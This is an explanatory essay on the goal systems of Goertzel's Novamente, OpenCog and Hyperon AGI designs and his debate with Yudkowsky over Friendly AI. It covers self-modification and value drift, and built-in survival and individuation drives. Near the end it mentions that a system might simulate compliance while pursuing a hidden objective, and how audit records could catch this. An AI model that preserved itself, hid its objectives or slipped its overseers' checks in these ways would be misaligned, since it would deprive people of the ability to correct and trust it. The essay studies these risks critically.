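# Ben Goertzel's Novamente and OpenCog: The Goal System and the Argument for Its Safety

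## Background: Goertzel's project and the idea of Friendly AI

Novamente and OpenCog are designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across many domains, as a human can. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI researcher, began Novamente with colleagues in 2001 and released large parts of it as the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. Both designs combine several kinds of learning and reasoning that share one store of knowledge. Goertzel argued that such a system would be more likely to treat humans well if its makers built in very general values, taught it more specific ones through experience and developed it in stages. His best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had published his own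 plan for a benevolent AI in 2001, and Goertzel worked out much of his position in reply to it.

### AGI, self-modification and hard takeoff

In his book *The Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. A program that only plays checkers has a simple goal in a simple environment, so it counts as narrow AI however well it plays. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) records that he later loosened this definition under the influence of David Weinbaum, a theorist who describes intelligence as a self-organising process. On Weinbaum's account, an intelligent system may adopt a goal, pursue it for a time and then drop it as another forms. This is awkward for anyone who hopes an AI will keep the values it starts with, because it implies that minds normally lose goals.

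Researchers still have no agreed test for AGI. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

An AI self-modifies when it rewrites its own code or design, usually to become more intelligent. In an essay on the morality of AGIs, Goertzel (2002) explains how this could lead to a "hard takeoff". An AGI of roughly human ability spends some of its effort on its own code and makes itself more intelligent. The improved version is better at the same work, so intelligence grows exponentially, at least in theory. An AGI that sets off this process is called a "seed AI". Goertzel found the scenario plausible, but said that nobody could estimate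 the exponent and that some unforeseen limit might stop the growth. People who took the idea seriously guessed that the takeoff would last anywhere from minutes to years. Safety would be difficult because the AI's values would have to survive a long series of rewrites, the later ones carried out by a mind that its makers could no longer control or understand.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel's curriculum vitae lists a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1989, then university posts in mathematics, computer science and cognitive science in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. From 1997 to 2001 he was chief technology officer of Webmind Inc. in New York, where he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers and helped raise $21 million. The company developed products to predict markets from text and to classify documents. Its larger ambition was to build a population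 of pattern-recognising software agents spread across the internet. Goertzel attributes the system's failure to become a practical AGI to the inadequate computing infrastructure of the time.

Goertzel started Novamente in mid-2001 with Cassio Pennachin, Andre Senna, Pei Wang and others. It kept Webmind's philosophy but reorganized the software. Webmind's outer loop ran through agents, each with its own functions, while Novamente's ran through cognitive processes, including logical reasoning, evolutionary program learning and attention allocation. These processes all acted on one network of nodes and links, the Atomspace. The new design suited ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor separate. Goals and feelings are nodes in the same network, so the processes that change the system's knowledge can also change the meaning of its goals.

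When Goertzel set out his case for the design's safety in 2002, the team had implemented less than a third of it, and the teaching on which much of the case depended was still some years away. In *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente*, Goertzel (2004) estimated that the design was roughly 50% implemented on 1 August 2004, up from about 30% in September 2003. He had not yet done any experiential teaching with it, because the learning and memory framework had to be in place first, but he hoped to take the first steps late in 2004.

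In the meantime, his company, Novamente LLC, won more than 20 consulting contracts for other work, including virtual dogs for online worlds and language tools for US Army intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues credit the Novamente effort with research papers and limited practical uses, especially in language processing and signals analysis.

In 2008 the company released significant portions of the code as OpenCog, and outside contributors began to extend it. The AGI design they pursued on this software is called CogPrime. Linas Vepstas wrote a tool for finding patterns in the Atomspace, which grew into a programming framework in its own right. But the system was hard to use and scale. When two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to the deep-learning library Torch, it was considerably slower than modern neural-network software. By about 2020 several developers were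 considering rebuilding the system almost from scratch, which led to OpenCog Hyperon.

Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. A MeTTa program is part of the Atomspace and works by rewriting parts of it, so it can in principle alter the network that contains it. Self-modification, a distant prospect in the Novamente papers, is therefore a basic operation in MeTTa, though rewriting a few nodes is a much smaller change than redesigning a mind.

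The project is still active. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), a paper for that August's AGI conference in Reykjavik, presents the system as a practical path to beneficial AGI and then to superintelligence. IT Brief Australia has reported a release with improved versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, aimed at developers who want to experiment. The project's forum, hyperon.discourse.group, describes its "Hyperon Experimental" software as a reference implementation for prototyping. None of this software has yet become the general intelligence that Goertzel set out to build, so his argument about its values still concerns a hypothetical system.

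### Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI"

SIAI published Yudkowsky's proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on 15 June 2001. Goertzel, then still at Webmind, praised it in a line at the front as the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly AI" to mean producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because this definition includes AIs far beyond the human level, Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a safeguard might work well for a while but would then fail completely.

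The proposal rests on a distinction between a supergoal, or top goal, which the AI holds for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it pursues because it expects the subgoal to serve another goal. Desirability flows backwards along predictions. In Yudkowsky's worked example, outcome A has a net desirability of 14.81, and some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A. All else being equal, E then has a desirability of

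0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29.

If A's net desirability falls to 10.06, E's falls to 8.35, because E has no value of its own. If the AI stops expecting E to lead to A, it has no reason to pursue E.

Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be the only top goal in such a system. The AI would improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. Friendliness would never have to overrule a rival goal, because a plan that did nothing for Friendliness would have no desirability. He warned programmers against the shortcut of making self-improvement a second top goal, even if they wanted the AI to spend most of its early effort on it. He said they should instead give the AI their own reason for wanting this, which is that humans would benefit later.

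This arrangement was also his answer to the problem of self-modification. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) gives a fair summary of the reasoning. No one can guarantee that Friendliness will last through repeated rewriting, but an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will rewrite itself to be more Friendly, so its successor is very likely to be Friendly too.

None of this tells the AI which actions are Friendly. Yudkowsky separated the content of Friendliness, meaning correct decisions in particular cases, from its acquisition, the ability to learn that content, and its structure, which makes the AI want to learn it. He thought structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI. He suggested that if the structure were good enough, programmers might teach the content largely by answering the AI's questions about hypothetical cases and real decisions and explaining their reasons, and the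 AI would generalise from the answers. His provisional view of the content centred on what people themselves want. The AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

He also wanted the AI to regard its current top goals as open to correction. In a mailing-list message from early 2002, Yudkowsky described them as a probabilistic approximation to what the goals are really about. He feared that an AI without this feature would forever defend its first version of the goals, however stupid or wrong. The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary of the proposal, describes the AI as having hypotheses about Friendliness, which it can revise based on what its programmers tell it. The AI would therefore always aim at Friendliness, but its idea of Friendliness could change.

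### The argument on SL4

Much of the debate took place on SL4, an e-mail discussion list about the far future of technology. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a moderated "topic focus" list that preferred advanced questions to a rehash of the basics. He and Goertzel were already trading comments there in 2000. Goertzel posted his account of Friendliness in Novamente to the list in March 2002, after Yudkowsky had asked him to explain the goal system. The post was an unpolished draft from a book chapter. Bill Hibbard, another critic of SIAI's approach, posted his *SIAI critique* to the list, and a lively discussion followed. Goertzel said that many of the ideas in his May 2002 essay came from these exchanges and from conversations in person with Yudkowsky and the AI developer Peter Voss.

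Goertzel and Yudkowsky both expected humans to teach the AI, and both thought a list of moral rules was hopeless, so their dispute was not over whether to program rules or teach values. Goertzel says that Yudkowsky's plan includes training by humans, with the AI kept off the internet until it has an adequate grasp of Friendliness.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about which values belong at the top of an AI's goal system. Goertzel thought that "be good to humans" was too specific and would seem unnatural to a mind very unlike ours. He preferred to start from abstract values, such as the creation and preservation of patterns, and to teach concern for humans underneath them. He based this on a theory of mind, the "dual network", in which more abstract items sit higher in a hierarchy and control the items below. He expected a self-modifying AI to drift towards that structure whatever its makers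 did, and to overturn a value system that began with a different one. This is a conjecture about minds in general, and Goertzel admitted that it was not a definitive rejection of Yudkowsky's plan. The objection also loses some force against a top goal that the AI is meant to keep revising. However, Yudkowsky had no working system to point to either. In a May 2002 thread quoted by Yudkowsky (2002) in *Re*, Goertzel remarked that everyone involved was offering heuristic arguments about the stability of a complex system, a subject on which intuition is often wrong.

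The other disagreement was about how much one has to understand before building an AI, and it depended largely on the speed of takeoff. As early as October 2000, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI whose intelligence would rise slowly, within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that designing for one made sense. "Creating Friendly AI" defends designing for a rapid rise with a comparison from engineering. A minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, but a tank may not be able to cross one built for minivans, so designers should plan for a hard takeoff and for having to get everything essential right the first time. The comparison holds as long as somebody knows how to build the stronger bridge. Yudkowsky conceded that an engineer can always choose assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible.

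In an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel proposed starting with early systems (artificial toddlers, video-game characters and helpers for scientists), studying their ethics along with their intelligence, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. His programme depends on this being true, because people need time to act on what they learn from the early systems. If a modest system could take off without much warning, the experiment itself would be dangerous.

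### SIAI and OpenCog

The two camps were partners for a short time. According to Goertzel's IEET essay, SIAI and Novamente LLC jointly provided the seed funding for OpenCog in 2008, and SIAI's support was instrumental in starting the project. Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at SIAI while it was helping to fund OpenCog, but he directed no other research there. The two camps discussed working in a more unified way but never did.

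The relationship weakened after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of SIAI to Michael Vassar. SIAI then decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. He described these changes without rancour, as normal for a small organisation. In the same essay, however, he attacked what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of safety will probably cause the end of humanity. He wrote that SIAI's research group was by then doing no practical AGI work, and that readers influenced by SIAI were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail.

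### What Goertzel claimed

Goertzel never promised that his AI would be safe. In the May 2002 essay, he wrote that his approach offers "no guarantee" that a vastly superhuman AGI will keep the values it began with, and he called the outcome "anybody's guess". He argued only that abstract values at the top, with more specific ones taught below them, have a better chance of lasting than either hard-wired moral rules or a goal system headed by Friendliness. As a remedy, he had suggested on SL4 in March keeping the AI in regular contact with people who would reinforce its idea of Friendliness, but he wrote that this was no "demonstrable panacea".

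In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still think Friendliness cannot be guaranteed, though they say they would love to be proven wrong. They look instead for ways to make new AGI systems "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. This aim is stronger than Goertzel's 2002 claim, which could be true even if every approach would probably fail and his were merely the least bad. Goertzel and Pitt do not estimate the odds.

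## How the goal system works

Because Novamente's goals are nodes in its general knowledge network, their effect on behaviour depends on how they connect to everything else there.

### Nodes and links

The nodes stand for things such as objects, concepts and procedures, and the links record relations between them. *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) describes the OpenCog version in detail. An InheritanceLink from "fish" to "animal" records that a fish is a kind of animal, and an EvaluationLink can connect "eat" to the ordered pair "cat" and "mouse". A link may join more than two nodes or point to another link, so the system can also qualify its own statements. In one of Goertzel's examples, a ContextLink records that Ben Goertzel is incompetent in the context of golf.

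Every node and link has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value gives a probability and the weight of evidence behind it. The attention value gives short-term and long-term importance, which guide how the system uses processing time and memory. For example, the system may be nearly certain that fish are animals but spend no time on that fact because its current tasks don't depend on it. In 2002, Goertzel wrote about "activation" rather than attention values, but it plays a similar role.

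Most nodes have no English name. The concept "cat" has a small core of logical relations and strong associations, which Goertzel calls the key, and a much larger web of weak associations, which he calls the map. If the system lost the key, it could probably rebuild it from the map, perhaps with small changes. Storing concepts this way makes memory robust, but it also means a programmer cannot simply read from the network what the system means by "happiness" or "friendly".

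### GoalNodes, FeelingNodes and pleasure

A GoalNode represents something the system tries to achieve, and a FeelingNode represents an internal state such as pleasure. The basic case is the PleasureNode, which Goertzel (2002) compares loosely to the signals that feed pleasure into a human brain. The system's simplest goal is to increase this node's satisfaction.

More complicated goals grow out of this one because what brings the most pleasure now may not bring the most in the long run. Maximising long-term pleasure is a hard optimisation problem, and to solve it the system has to create many subgoals, a lot of which have no visible connection with pleasure. For example, a system that gets pleasure from new patterns might adopt the subgoal of clearing out its memory to make room for more. Goertzel distinguishes this basic pleasure from happiness, which is a complex pattern of activity across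 the whole mind.

On this account, Novamente pursues a signal inside itself. Yudkowsky's AI was meant to pursue an outcome in the world, human benefit, and to value everything else as a means to it. Novamente would value human benefit only to the extent that someone had connected it with pleasure or given it weight as a goal in its own right.

### Approximating a hierarchy

The second possibility is the subject of the draft on Friendliness that Goertzel posted to SL4 in March 2002. It concerns a GoalNode named MaximizeFriendliness, which he considered very close to Yudkowsky's concept. Novamente's goal system is not "intrinsically hierarchical", Goertzel wrote, so this node does not outrank the others by design. But the designers could get roughly the effect Yudkowsky wanted by changing the system's settings. They would constantly pump activation into MaximizeFriendliness, and they would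 encourage the system to form links of the type

InheritanceLink G MaximizeFriendliness

where G is any other GoalNode. The pumping would make the system pursue Friendliness avidly, and the links would make it represent its other goals as subgoals of Friendliness.

This example illustrates the effect with an invented formula and numbers, since Goertzel's draft contains neither. Suppose three other goals each have some activation of their own, and each also receives a share of MaximizeFriendliness's activation equal to the strength of its link. The system works on whichever of the three has the highest total activation.

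| Goal | Own activation | Link strength | Total if MaximizeFriendliness has 10 | Total if it has 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the teacher | 10 | 0.8 | 18 | 90 |
| Find new patterns | 40 | 0.3 | 43 | 70 |
| Free up memory | 20 | 0.4 | 24 | 60 |

Without pumping, the system looks for new patterns. With pumping, it helps its teacher, because 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90.

This resembles Yudkowsky's hierarchy but is looser. Suppose the system discovers that its search for patterns does humans no good, and the link strength falls to 0. The goal of finding patterns still has 40 units of activation that do not come from Friendliness, whereas in a strict hierarchy it would have no activation. More pumping makes those 40 units matter less but does not remove them.

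Encouraging the system to form these links is also risky, because their strengths should reflect evidence. If the encouragement alone raised the strength of the "find new patterns" link from 0.3 to 0.7, that goal's total would be 110, and it would overtake helping the teacher. The system would return to its earlier behavior but now count it as Friendliness. An InheritanceLink is also an odd way to represent a subgoal. Helping a teacher may be a kind of friendliness, but freeing up memory is at most a means to it.

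Goertzel had a different worry, that the meaning of Friendliness would drift as the system rewrote the nodes and links around it.

### Easy and Hard values

By May 2002 Goertzel was arguing that the top-level values should be more abstract, with "be good to humans" taught as a lower-level value. He divided his preferred values into Easy and Hard, according to how easily a programmer could build them in.

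The Easy values are abstract enough for the system to measure mathematically. The PleasureNode is wired so that its satisfaction increases when the system creates new patterns, knows a diverse set of patterns, or preserves old patterns that have been useful to it.

Goertzel also gave early prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy. He thought an AGI could in theory do without this goal, because a system that valued helping others and creating things would come to value itself as a means to those ends. In practice, a prototype had to immediately treat using up all its memory as bad, without first working out that this would eventually be bad for other beings and the universe. Goertzel thought designers might be able to remove the goal from a more mature system. The need to make health a separate goal, when it should have been a subgoal, is a small piece of practical evidence against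 a strict hierarchy, at least for immature systems. Yudkowsky had warned programmers against making self-improvement a separate goal in this way.

The Hard values concern life and the happiness of others. Goertzel thought that compassion, the capacity to feel indirectly what others feel, would be the key to having future AGIs treat humans well. But a young Novamente has no concept of life or happiness. Humans can hold such values from the start partly because they are born with much of their perceptual wiring, including brain circuits for recognising faces. A programmer cannot tell Novamente to feel pleasure when people are happy if it cannot recognise a happy person. By the time it can, its mind will probably be too complex for people to alter easily.

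Goertzel did not expect designers to succeed by waiting for the system to form a concept of human happiness and then linking that concept to pleasure. The concept would be spread over many nodes and links, so it would be hard to find, and adding a link might change the concept itself. He also thought the system would be relatively likely to undo the change when it later modified itself. He preferred to let teachers directly increase the system's pleasure when it was around living beings and happy people. This requires sensors that can detect signs of life and emotion. Novamente had none, and the team had put off that work for at least a couple of years. Goertzel warned that a system lacking such sensors could become superhumanly intelligent without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy, and might devote itself to mathematics or weather data instead.

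This scheme puts human welfare in the less secure part of the value system. The patterns that the PleasureNode rewards need not involve people. Humans produce many patterns, so an AI that valued patterns would have some reason to keep humans around, but perhaps only until it found a richer source. Goertzel himself guessed that the Easy values were more likely than the Hard ones to survive drastic self-modification.

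### Joy, growth and choice

Two years later Goertzel looked for a way to make values part of the system's thinking instead of leaving them to a few nodes. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) set out these values as the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, which is to maximise happiness, growth and choice.

Goertzel built the principle in stages. If happiness were the only value, the best possible universe might be one endless wave of ecstasy with no minds or lives in it. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. These two values still did not protect humans, because people are far from maximally happy and, as he wrote, "we are basically begging to be transcended". He then added choice, which lets sentient beings decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation.

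However, Goertzel weighs choice alongside happiness and growth rather than treating it as an absolute right. When two beings' wills conflict, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. A superintelligence could nearly always argue that its own choice would do so. Humans would most need the principle's protection in a direct conflict with an AI, but that is where it is weakest.

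Novamente could hold joy, growth and choice as explicit goals, but Goertzel thought it at least as important to build them into its ordinary processes. Designers could reward the process that invents concepts for producing ones that contain a lot of new pattern, and ones that tend to produce positive feelings when the system thinks about them. They could also steer logical inference towards surprising conclusions, and towards conclusions that the system expects to go along with its own happiness. Goertzel thought the architecture already included choice, because Novamente consists of many semi-autonomous software agents that make their own decisions within limits set by the whole system.

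Removing the values from a system built this way would be harder, because they would not all be in one place. But the values built into the mechanisms differ from those in the principle. The principle concerns happiness throughout the universe, while the reward for new concepts depends on the system's own feelings. Giving software agents freedom inside a program does not make the program respect the freedom of people outside it. Steering inference towards agreeable conclusions could also encourage wishful thinking.

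Goertzel partly addressed the gap between self and others by proposing a "Universal Mind Simulator", an AI with sub-units that study and simulate other minds. He found the idea appealing but considered it riskier than an AI designed to keep human society stable. He admitted that the whole approach suits only abstract values, and called it "almost absurd" to try to build "be nice to humans" into a system's logic.

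### Goals and demands in OpenCog

OpenCog has an explicit way to represent means and ends. The CogPrime design uses rules that Goertzel calls cognitive schematics:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

The system estimates the probability that carrying out a given procedure in a given context will achieve a goal. Goertzel's examples in the CogPrime overview involve a virtual dog. When a stick is nearby and its owner says "fetch", the dog tries to learn a procedure that will achieve its goal of pleasing its owner. To judge whether asking Bob for food will work, it looks back at occasions when it or other dogs asked Bob for things. It can also derive subgoals, such as following other dogs if it notices that they are often on their way to food.

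The top goals depend on the application. For a robot in a preschool, Goertzel suggested pleasing the teacher, learning new information and skills, and protecting the robot's body. For characters in a virtual world, the team borrowed from Psi theory, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's account of motivation and action, in which an agent tries to keep its demands satisfied. Goertzel and Pitt mention demands for energy, certainty and affiliation. The agent needs energy to keep functioning, the demand for certainty encourages it to explore and predict its world, and the demand for affiliation leads it to seek the company and attention of others.

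In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues turned part of Dörner's theory into a computer model of emotion and used it to control a virtual robot in a game world. In OpenCog, the OpenPsi software also chooses between rules. It gives each rule a weight based on whether its context holds, its truth value, its short-term importance and the urgency of the goals it might satisfy. OpenPsi is more likely to select a rule with a higher weight. An action can therefore become more or less likely as the agent's demands change, even if its beliefs stay the same.

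When a student asked on the OpenCog mailing list which part of the system handled planning (qwerty mnbvc, 2020, *Goal Planning*), Goertzel replied that OpenPsi selected actions but did not plan "except at the trivial level". The project had abandoned its dedicated planner and had not yet replaced it. A system that pursues Friendliness through long chains of subgoals needs a capable planner, so the games could not show how such a system would behave.

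Explicit goals are also only part of what drives an OpenCog system. Implicit goals exist as "maps", habitual patterns of activity that no one has written down as goals. For example, a character that often receives rewards near its teacher might start habitually following people around, although it has no GoalNode for doing so. Some activity is "spontaneous", with no goal behind it, and someone who checked only the list of top goals would miss both this activity and the implicit goals.

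### The move towards hierarchy

Goertzel and Pitt nevertheless recommended in 2012 that AGI designers create "stable, hierarchy-dominated goal systems". A designer would choose one or more top goals, and the system would derive subgoals from them and devote a significant share of its activity, though not necessarily all, to pursuing them. The top goals should include better understanding the other top goals and how they relate, so that the system can balance conflicting goals instead of swinging between them. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted a network of related concepts to define each goal. If someone removed the goal itself, the surrounding concepts might still have a similar influence.

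Goertzel and Pitt knew that an explicit goal hierarchy departs from human psychology. People adopt and drop goals, pursue several incompatible ones at once, and are often wrong about what they are pursuing. One could object that the human design is at least known to support moderately ethical behaviour, while nobody knows how a less human design would behave. They replied that humans are not consistently ethical and often abuse power. Human empathy also comes partly from bodily experience, such as being held by a parent, which a robot or chat program would lack even if its motivations were copied from ours. These are good reasons to distrust a copy of human motivation in a powerful machine, but weaker reasons to think an explicit hierarchy would be better, because the effect of greater intelligence on such a hierarchy is just as hard to predict. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a system with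 explicit goals might still act against those goals.

Recommending a goal hierarchy brought Goertzel closer to Yudkowsky. In 2002 he said that designers could approximate a hierarchy if they wanted one, and he argued against putting Friendliness at the top. In 2012 he and Pitt recommended a hierarchy and wrote that the next step was to choose top goals in accordance with "human-Friendliness". They still allowed for several top goals and for undirected activity, which Yudkowsky's plan did not.

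Goertzel and Pitt said that they had not chosen the demands OpenCog used at the time specifically to promote Friendliness, and that they were mainly studying how the demands interacted. Even the demand for affiliation is a desire for company and attention, which an agent can have without being kind. In the CogPrime overview of the same year, Goertzel claimed that an AGI with rigorous reasoning and a "commonsensically ethical goal system" should reliably behave much more ethically than any human. The claim depends on someone having already supplied the ethical goals, and OpenCog had none, so it could not be used to test the claim.

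### Motivation in Hyperon

For Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, Goertzel has returned to the idea of a mind with competing drives. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes a balance between two drives: individuation, to survive and keep one's identity, and self-transcendence, to grow into something one's earlier self could not have understood. In a framework called MetaMo, these drives are "overgoals" that sit above the ordinary goals. A page on the Hyperon forum, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, advertises the framework as a way to ensure "stability, adaptability, and ethical alignment" and links to its code.

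*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) combines MetaMo with a version of OpenPsi for agents that work mainly through conversation. It replaces bodily demands with needs such as competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, nurturing and legitimacy (which covers ethical and safety limits). The agent tries to keep each need within a target band rather than maximise it, which is a considerable change from the earlier MaximizeFriendliness node. Mikeda and Goertzel want to avoid a "pathological caretaker" that pursues nurturing forever.

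The urge to act on need i is

uᵢ = ωᵢ × φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the importance of the need, tᵢ its target, nᵢ its current level, and φᵢ a function that can make large gaps much more pressing than small ones. (Mikeda and Goertzel call nᵢ a deficit, but the urge would then fall as the deficit grew.) In their example, a distressed student opens a session with a meditation guide. The needs for nurturing, affinity and competence become urgent, and the agent decides to empathise and then guide the student's breathing.

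A scoring rule compares the possible actions:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (∏ⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) × ∏ₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

For each goal i, the rule takes the geometric mean of the pᵢ considerations C in favour of the action, so that one very good feature cannot hide a very bad one. Considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. It then multiplies the result by the goal's weight w and by 1 − D for every "discouragement" D. Mikeda and Goertzel write that this gives strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, a "veto-like" force.

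As written, however, the rule lets an objection cancel only its own goal's part of the score. Suppose there are two goals, competence (weight 0.7) and legitimacy (weight 0.3). A reckless action rates 0.9 for competence and meets a total objection, D = 1, under legitimacy, so it scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.63. A safe action rates 0.5 for competence and 0.8 for legitimacy, with no objections, so it scores 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59, which is lower than the reckless action's score. For a serious objection to veto an action, the designers would have to enter it under every goal or apply it to the whole score.

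Urgency could weaken the objections further. The agent combines this careful evaluation with a fast path that responds to the most pressing need with minimal deliberation. Urgency and arousal give the fast path more influence, while ambiguity, uncertainty and risks to legitimacy give it less, so the outcome in an emergency depends on how the designers weight these factors.

MetaMo is meant to keep the system's motivation stable as all this goes on. If F is the update that takes one state of goals and moods to the next, and d is the distance between two states, MetaMo requires that

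d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1.

Small disturbances then cannot grow into large differences in behaviour over a few cycles. But the condition does not preserve the values a system starts with. Two systems with the same inputs and very different goals come to within about ε/(1 − c) of each other after repeated updates. Where they end up depends on the update rule, so the rule would have to lead to good values. Mikeda and Goertzel have not yet connected the guarantee mathematically to their scoring rule, and they say their treatment of values and legitimacy needs more formal work.

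They present the design as a partly formalised synthesis, not a complete working system. They warn that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective, so they propose keeping records of its motivational states, actions and confidence that people can audit. This helps only if the recorded variables account for what the system does. A large language model may help suggest the candidate actions, and the records need not show why it suggested some and left out others.

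## Teaching values by experience, and the objection that failure would be silent

Goertzel expected to give his AI most of its human values by teaching it. His case for this is spread across papers and e-mails, and it has four premises:

- Human values are largely tacit, so nobody can write them out as rules.
- Shared experience is the best way to convey them.
- Young AGI systems will show their makers how the ethics of AGI works.
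- Progress will be gradual enough for people to use what they learn.

Goertzel and Pitt compare human values to language and perception, which also seem too complex for any compact set of logical rules. Much of human ethics is habit, and people often do the right thing without being able to explain why. Goertzel also relied on shared experience partly because of how language is learned. In his 2004 teaching plan, he wrote that the meanings of prepositions are very hard to teach to an AI that shares no physical or simulated world with its teachers. An AI can learn "toward" by watching someone walk toward a wall, and presumably it could learn "fair" by watching people share things.

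Teaching by experience would explain how an AI comes to know human values, but the AI also has to care about them. A con artist may know what other people value without caring about it. The teaching has to change the system's goals as well as its beliefs, and the teachers need some way to tell whether it has done so.

The other two premises concern what the developers learn. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that progress would be slow enough for people to reconsider their ideas about ethics at each new level of intelligence. They recommended starting serious AGI work early, because the same ideas would allow much faster development once hardware and programming tools improved. In 2012 they saw no danger of practical work outpacing ethical theory. But an early start may also make the dangerous stage arrive sooner, so it gains time for ethics only if theory advances faster than the systems do.

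### Six kinds of ethical knowledge

Goertzel and Pitt connect ethics with six kinds of memory and think a mature mind should balance them all. They match each kind of memory to a form of communication a teacher can use.

| Memory | Ethical knowledge | Way of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Judging a situation by similar past ones | Evoking a scene or story |
| Sensorimotor | Feeling what others feel by mirroring them | Creating a picture or sound that evokes an experience |
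| Declarative | Reasoned moral judgement | Explaining in words |
| Procedural | Good habits | Showing an action to imitate |
| Attentional | Noticing when ethics matters | Pointing something out |
| Intentional | Managing one's goals, such as deciding when ends justify means | Telling the learner one's own goal |

In OpenCog, a teacher would place the agent in an ethical scenario and comment on its choices. The agent would remember these episodes, look for patterns in them and use probabilistic logic to apply the patterns to new cases. A perceptual interface would give it something like empathy by bringing another agent's emotional state to the centre of its attention. It could then learn to expect similar emotions in agents it had not met. The problem with the Hard values is that a young system cannot recognise a happy person, and this approach addresses that only if someone builds the interface.

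Goertzel and Pitt also hoped that habits of attention would protect early lessons. These habits fade slowly once formed, so a system that learned to notice ethical considerations when young might resist less ethical habits later, though a bad habit would be equally hard to remove.

### Stages of ethical development

The teaching should also suit the learner's stage of development. Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed a theory of these stages in 2008. It combines Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral development, which centres on justice, with Carol Gilligan's, which centres on empathy and relationships.

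At the pre-ethical stage, a system has erratic empathy and no consistent regard for others. At the conventional stage, it understands the Golden Rule, has a limited grasp of other minds and empathises mainly with those who resemble it. At the mature stage, it tries to make its principles coherent and uses reason to extend its empathy to unfamiliar people and situations. At the final, "enlightened" stage, it has compassion for all sentient beings, gives up the illusion of moral certainty and watches itself for lapses.

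Goertzel and Bugaj thought a system must integrate logic and empathy to reach maturity. Goertzel and Pitt extended this requirement to all six kinds of ethical knowledge. In practice, this means teachers should avoid lecturing an AI on the nature of justice before it has learned to share with its peers.

These stages would be a poor test of safety, because they describe how a system reasons and behaves but only partly specify its motives. The description of mature ethics even allows for "rationalized, moderated selfishness", so a selfish AI that found cooperation useful could meet much of it.

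### Teachers and self-improvement

Goertzel and Pitt would initially bias OpenCog's goals towards seeking its teachers' approval. Teachers should reward or reproach the system in real situations and explain why. They should also follow their own principles, since the system will watch how they treat others. If it notices an inconsistency, it can ask about it and may learn something subtle about human ethics.

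The system could later learn from many people at once by controlling characters in online worlds. Goertzel and Pitt suggest giving more weight to feedback from people who seem more socially accepted, judged for example by how often others seek them out again. This measures popularity, which is at best a rough guide to ethics.

Goertzel and Pitt want the system to involve humans and other AGIs closely when it begins to improve itself, even if this slows the process. They note that this is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", the proposal to confine an AI and limit its contact with the world. The system would need a strong built-in motivation to consult others, so the safeguard works only if an important part of its motivation is already right. They also suggest a community of AGIs with similar ethics, whose members could correct one that went astray. They concede that this would not protect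 anyone if a single member went through a hard takeoff while its ethics changed.

### What the developers tried

Under the 2004 plan, Novamente would learn in a simulated world as "Novababy". Goertzel borrowed a method from researchers who teach parrots to speak. One human plays the teacher and another plays a student who behaves like a clever parrot, and they sometimes swap roles. Early lessons would cover prepositions and simple errands, such as fetching the first red object from the next room. Most of the first tasks would involve helping others, so that the system learned cooperation as it learned to think. Copies of Novamente would also share perceptions and feelings to encourage empathy.

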